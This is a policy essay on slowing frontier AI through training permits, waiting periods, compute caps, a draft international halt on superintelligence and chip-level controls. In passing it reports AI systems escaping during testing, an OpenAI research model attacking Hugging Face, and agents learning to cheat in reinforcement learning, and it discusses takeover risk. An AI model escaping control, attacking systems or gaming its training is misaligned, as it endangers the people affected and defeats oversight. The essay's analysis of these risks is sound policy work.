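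### Where one training run ends and the next begins

A permit for a training run makes sense only if the run has a beginning and an end. Pre-training usually has both, but post-training can go on for months while the developer releases improved versions, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If the threshold for a permit is 10^26 FLOP, a company could avoid needing one by doing ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights. Regulators can prevent this by counting all the compute used to train a set of weights since they were random numbers. This count would still miss some of the compute behind a model trained by distillation, which starts from new weights but benefits from the compute spent on the model it copies.

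The alternative is to approve a company's whole research programme for a fixed period, such as three months. The company would describe the compute it intended to use, the abilities it expected and the results that would make it stop. This approach suits continuous training better, and it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. But the regulator would know less about each model and would have to rely on embedded evaluators to notice when a company departed from its plan.

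Amodei's waiting period has a similar problem, because it would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a company updates its internal model every week and each version is 2% better than the last by some measure. No single update looks significant, but after 12 weeks the model is about 27% better (1.02^12). To prevent this, the law would have to require that each version be compared with the last one that completed its wait.

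### How much a wait would slow development

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models takes four months (about 120 days) to produce, and that a company has to wait 75 days, the midpoint of Amodei's range, before using a new model to build the next. If research stops during the wait, the cycle grows to 195 days, and the number of generations per year falls from about 3.0 (365 ÷ 120) to 1.9 (365 ÷ 195).

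However, the company's staff could continue their research during the 75-day wait using the previous model, which is only one generation behind. If they worked at half their usual pace, they would complete 37.5 days' worth of research in that time and need another 82.5 days afterwards, for a cycle of about 158 days.

| Pace of research during the wait | Days per generation | Generations per year |
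|---|---|---|
| Research stops | 195 | 1.9 |
| 50% of the usual pace | 158 | 2.3 |
| 80% of the usual pace | 135 | 2.7 |
| No waiting period | 120 | 3.0 |

The second row may be close to the most that a 75-day wait could achieve today. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as without it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Removing all AI help would therefore slow progress to slightly more than half its current pace, and the waiting period removes only the newest model.

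The effect should grow if AI takes over more of the research and each model is much more useful than the one before. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that this may soon become possible and that no company should do it.

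Forecasts of the total delay are modest:

| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The first two estimates are Lifland's and assume that every small improvement has to wait, starting in January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the other two. All four use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up, so they don't independently confirm one another, and nobody has yet observed the events that the model describes. But they are all far below the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

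A second purpose of a waiting period is to give evaluators time to test a finished model before its developer depends on it. They would need to test it on realistic work, which has revealed misbehaviour that OpenAI's standard evaluations missed. The weights could still be stolen, or the model could escape during testing.

Enforcing the wait would require distinguishing research that makes models more capable from other work. The distinction could be unclear if, for example, an engineer asked the new model to fix a bug in software that both the safety and pre-training teams use. Officials would need records of what the model did, and evaluators inside the company to interpret them.

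### Anthropic's 14 days and stricter alternatives

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and may lengthen it.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. OpenAI had paused after its models escaped, but Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes are useful even if the delay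 hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland estimates that the delay shifts that date by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. The pause widens the gap between internal and public models while research continues, as *Beware delaying public deployment* warned. Anthropic has limited the effect somewhat by also delaying full internal use of one frontier model.

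Critics who want much slower progress were unimpressed by Anthropic's offer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens the offer to slowing to 85. Häggström supposes that six generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, in which case six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days.

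The idea has at least two stronger versions. Westover suggests barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on more capable models. In their example of a company's accounts, that share is 64%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of research by about a year.

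A cap on compute does not require anyone to decide whether a model is "significantly" better, and it leaves companies free to use their chips to serve customers or do safety research. But auditors would have to verify how each company used its chips, and companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research. A cap would also burden developers much more than a 14-day wait would, so they would resist it harder.

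### Regulatory capture and smaller companies

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on frontier AI on the same day. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit, for example by making it harder for new companies to compete.

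Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The November outline partly answers this objection by giving the decisions to government, but a company that writes the first draft of a law can still influence the limits in that law.

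In October Sacks criticised an earlier draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier AI. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. His criticism of the threshold is fair, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold would therefore cover models trained with less compute than a model more than three years old.

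The costs would also be proportionally higher for smaller developers. As a hypothetical example, if audits, assessments and embedded evaluators cost each company $20 million a year, compliance would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. A law could avoid most of this disparity by covering only the largest spenders, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because waiting most harms whichever company is ahead. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor 75 days behind could catch up while the leader waits, if its own model is too weak to trigger a wait.

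According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling the leading companies to go ahead and slow down without pretending that they needed permission. Anthropic could indeed have adopted a 60-day wait in November, but it chose 14 days. The usual explanation for the shorter wait is competition from companies that don't wait.

### The antitrust problem

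Competing companies that agree to wait before training risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers consider the companies' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement.

Publicly supporting a policy is different from agreeing to carry it out, and companies may ask the government for regulation that affects them all. A private deal among all the companies to wait 75 days would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, even if safety was the only motive, because customers would get better models later and the companies could save money by competing less. Saunders reports that members of Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the developers wanted.

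A compulsory waiting period would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies don't make an agreement with each other by obeying the same law. They would still have to be careful about discussing release dates or research plans when advising officials on the length of the wait. Without such a law or an exemption, a company's safest course is to choose its own waiting period without consulting its rivals.

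## Proposed treaties to stop the training of more powerful models

National permits and waiting periods do not bind developers in other countries. Some researchers therefore want governments to agree to stop the training of more powerful models everywhere until people know how to make them safe. If the halt held, it would address theft, internal accidents and foreign releases, but only for new models.

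### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The idea reached a wide audience on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Its 31,810 signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The companies kept training, and OpenAI did not pause development over safety until 2026.

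Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, explaining that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Fortune, 2023). The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That would be harder to argue today, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best public models when Moonshot published it. The institute also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause short enough to protect the American lead would therefore have been too short to complete those reforms.

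Later proposals went further. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

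The institute's website has listed both 71,390 and 134,015 signatures for this statement. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the signers, this time including Hinton. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people agreed with the demand in the organisers' own poll, while 5% supported the status quo. But agreeing with a pollster is much easier than accepting the drawbacks of a ban. The statement also leaves out who would enforce one.

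*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a draft agreement with fifteen articles covering computing power, chips, research and the use of force.

### The argument for stopping before training

The case for a halt rests on four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI with goals that conflict with ours could permanently take control from humanity, and would probably cause our extinction. It would be dangerous as soon as someone ran it, whether or not its developer released it.
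2. Today's training methods do not reliably give a model the goals its developer intends.
3. Nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, and tests afterwards cannot yet rule out danger.
4. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

If all four claims are true, governments have to act together and before training begins, because approval before release comes too late and a halt in one country is not enough.

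Some critics of the argument doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would turn against people. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, which gives the critics some support, but few industries could operate with even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

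Amodei accepts that the risk is serious but thinks developers can build powerful AI safely. Others hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that any system strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

Supporters of training permits reject the third premise, at least in part. They think a regulator can catch a dangerous ability during training by testing saved copies of the model often enough. Scher and colleagues would rather set a limit well below the point where models become dangerous, because nobody knows where that point is and a mistake could be permanent.

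Hinton raised a different objection in 2023, that no government can make the whole world stop. Someone can accept every premise of the case for stopping and still hold this view. The draft agreement is mainly an attempt to answer this objection.

### Limits on training and registration of chips

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body beneath it would supervise training and inspections. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

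The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer shows inspectors its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
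| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's training compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with nearly six times as much compute as the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to allow for improvements in training methods. They would have preferred to limit a model's abilities, but a regulator can't measure those before training, whereas it can calculate the number of operations.

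The limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a registered site. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the list every 90 days. Smaller clusters could stay unregistered because they are slow. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

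Inspectors would then monitor what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun part of a job to check that the owner had described it truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run an existing model but make it harder to train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

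The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Under the AI draft, if one country refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

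### Limits on research and the use of force

A cap on compute does not stop researchers from getting more out of the same compute. The draft would therefore prohibit or monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. However, millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers might make progress on a completely different approach. A ban on publishing such work would also face a much stronger First Amendment challenge than a limit on computing power. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as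 secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could face sanctions if they pursued superintelligence. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", such as hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

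Attacking a data centre in a country outside the agreement is the most dangerous part of the plan. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but that country has made no such promise. Intelligence can also be wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in every 100 suspicious data centres hides a banned project, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of real projects but wrongly flag 10% of innocent sites. They would flag about 11 of every 100 sites, and only about one of those would hide a banned project. An inspection could clear the other ten, but a country outside the agreement does not have to let inspectors in.

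Scher and colleagues state the threat of force explicitly, though similar treaties often leave it unstated, because they think this makes it a stronger deterrent. They cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other, so the agreement between these two leading members would depend mostly on a shared fear of superintelligence.

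A milder international system would let training continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to check that each country properly regulates large training runs. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This is plausible because one to three companies dominate many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The system would suit people who trust tests during training, but not those who think that no regulator can yet tell a safe run from a dangerous one.

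### Controls inside the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips enforced the rules themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" made up of tracking, trade rules and controls on hardware. They compare four kinds of hardware control:

| Control | How it works | Estimated research time | Main weakness |
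|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The chip counts operations and stops at a limit | Several years | A developer can split one large run into many small ones |
| Offline licence | The chip has a quota of operations and needs a new licence when it runs out | Under a year | Owners may tamper with the software or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group | Under a year | New methods train models over slow connections |
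| Model locking | The chip encrypts the trained weights | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model |

Suppose each offline licence allows 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 working at half its standard speed would use that up in about 23 days. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,000 licences, so the issuing authority would notice. But serving customers also uses up the quota, and the authority would still have to find out what the chips had been doing.

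Inspectors might require slow connections between chips, but this has already become a less useful way to limit training. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which chips needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed to train a large model with similar results.

Model locking is the closest hardware equivalent of a release licence. The chips used to train a model encrypt any weights that leave them. The developer can train and test the model on approved chips, but nobody can run it elsewhere without a decryption key. An outside body, such as a national regulator or an international agency, holds the key and hands it over only after approving the model's release. Several countries could each hold part of the key, so that no single government could approve a release alone.

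Encrypting a model's weights would help against theft in a way that a paper licence cannot, because a thief who copied the encrypted files could not run the model. This protection would end if the regulator let the developer publish the weights, because the regulator could not restrict access to them again.

Al Ramiah and colleagues state that locking does not prevent misuse by the developer. The model has to work on approved chips so that it can be tested, and those chips are in the developer's own data centre. An employee could use the model there for an attack, or the model could pursue a harmful goal of its own. Locking would not have stopped OpenAI's research model from attacking Hugging Face, because the model ran on computers where OpenAI was entitled to run it. They therefore recommend combining locking with limits on training.

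### How a fixed limit loses its force

Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If governments adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP today and this trend continued, after three years a permitted run could achieve what would now take 27 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

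The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after three years, in today's terms | Cap needed by then to keep the same level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 10^21 |

Unregistered chips would become more dangerous as training methods improved. A cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to match a 10^24 FLOP training run. If training efficiency tripled every year, then three years from now the same cluster would need only 27 days. To keep the original protection, the authorities would have to register hardware less powerful than a single H100, which would bring them close to inspecting home computers.

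Other research suggests that the rate at which training becomes more efficient is hard to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or roughly 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Efficiency at the frontier may therefore be improving faster than Patel and Han's figures imply, while a low cap on training compute would become less effective more slowly than the frontier advances.

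In November 2026, METR found signs of faster progress in the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

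It would be a mistake to put this seven into the table as a yearly gain in efficiency, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and the data come from one company over less than a year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and extra computing power at once. On this account, the jump came from a backlog, and the pace should slow. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a cap set in 2026 would weaken faster than Scher and colleagues assumed.

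Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly lower the compute threshold based on broad tests of ability. If a new model matched the previous best score with half the compute, the panel would know that the threshold had become too high.

A treaty could also limit the loss itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a shared measure for pacing development. A limit on loss would not weaken as methods improved, because a more efficient developer would reach it sooner. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, largely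 because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's agents learned to look for ways to cheat.

Even without a ban on research, a cap on compute would somewhat slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a halt cut research compute to a tenth and the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35% of its previous pace (0.1^0.45). A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become about 1.5-fold, so over three years better methods would weaken the cap by a factor of about 3 instead of 27. The formula is only a rough model, but it suggests that limits on compute and limits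 on research support each other.

Another assumption in the draft is out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research, so inspectors would now also have to check what people used existing models for. According to the draft's commentary, this is much harder than detecting a training run.

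### Secret projects and the end of a halt

A country that cheated could gain an enormous advantage over those that complied. Scher and colleagues expect satellites, electricity records, chip sales and whistleblowers to expose most large projects. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find, and that finding one with 10,000 is probably feasible. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

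A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take just over three years. Detection can therefore prevent a violator from quickly repeating the largest known training runs, but it is not good enough to enforce the cap itself. Better training methods would make violations easier each year, which is another reason the draft treaty limits research. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since people inside a secret project may fear the result as much as people outside it.

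The end of a halt could be dangerous even if everyone had complied, because companies might stockpile chips and ideas during the halt and then use them all at once. For example, if the supply of chips doubled and methods became three times as efficient every year, a three-year halt that limited only training would leave developers able to do 216 times as much as before (8 × 27). If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar has already happened on a small scale.

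The 2023 letter was vulnerable to this objection because it asked companies to stop only their largest training runs. The 2025 draft is less vulnerable because it restricts research and lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps, with tests after each. Some jump in capabilities would remain, since some research would continue despite a ban.

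There is no agreement on what would end the halt. The superintelligence statement makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition but doesn't define it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Researchers would have to build that record on weaker models, and it might not apply to stronger ones. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept that it might last decades, and argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because they can always shorten it.

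### Lost benefits, cyber defence and state power

A halt would delay the benefits of more powerful models. The draft tries to limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models and exempting specialised systems, such as those that diagnose disease or discover drugs. But the exemptions would not cover general-purpose models. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using a model that gw links to the same surge in pretraining.

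The lives lost by delaying more powerful AI can be compared with the risk of extinction. If such AI would save five million lives a year, a ten-year halt would lose 50 million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the halt would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points (50 million ÷ 8 billion). By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a halt to remove most of it would favor one, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would not.

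People who defend computer networks would also miss out on stronger models, but so would most attackers. That may help the defenders, who could use today's models to fix old flaws during the halt while criminals got no better tools. The exception is a state with a secret project, whose targets would have nothing comparable. Scher and colleagues also doubt that better defences could ever keep up with every new weapon, and give engineered diseases as an example.

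The objection about state power is harder to dismiss. Governments would track chips, approve experiments and question scientists about their work. Other members could recommend changes to the agreement, but only the Executive Council could adopt them, so India or France might have to accept rules written by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could dominate everyone else. That is a good reason to fear the race to superintelligence, but an authoritarian government would still welcome a treaty that required it to monitor researchers.

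### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues calculate that an American halt without China might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the two countries stopped, they might gain a couple of years. Any lengthy halt would therefore require at least an agreement between them.

Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US and Chinese governments would hold regular discussions on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump announced agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

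US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

None of this limits training, but it resembles the opening steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, including a hotline between the two governments and a joint declaration by their leaders. Their staged plan would use these steps to build trust before chip registration began. Trump's refusal to slow AI development and the new American controls on computing power for Chinese companies make the later stages harder to reach.

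UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). In 2023, he had supported an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a framework could create the inspectors and shared standards that a halt would need, but he did not call for a limit on compute, and he cannot compel any country to accept one.

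Smaller groups have reached agreements faster by committing to less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, committing to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.
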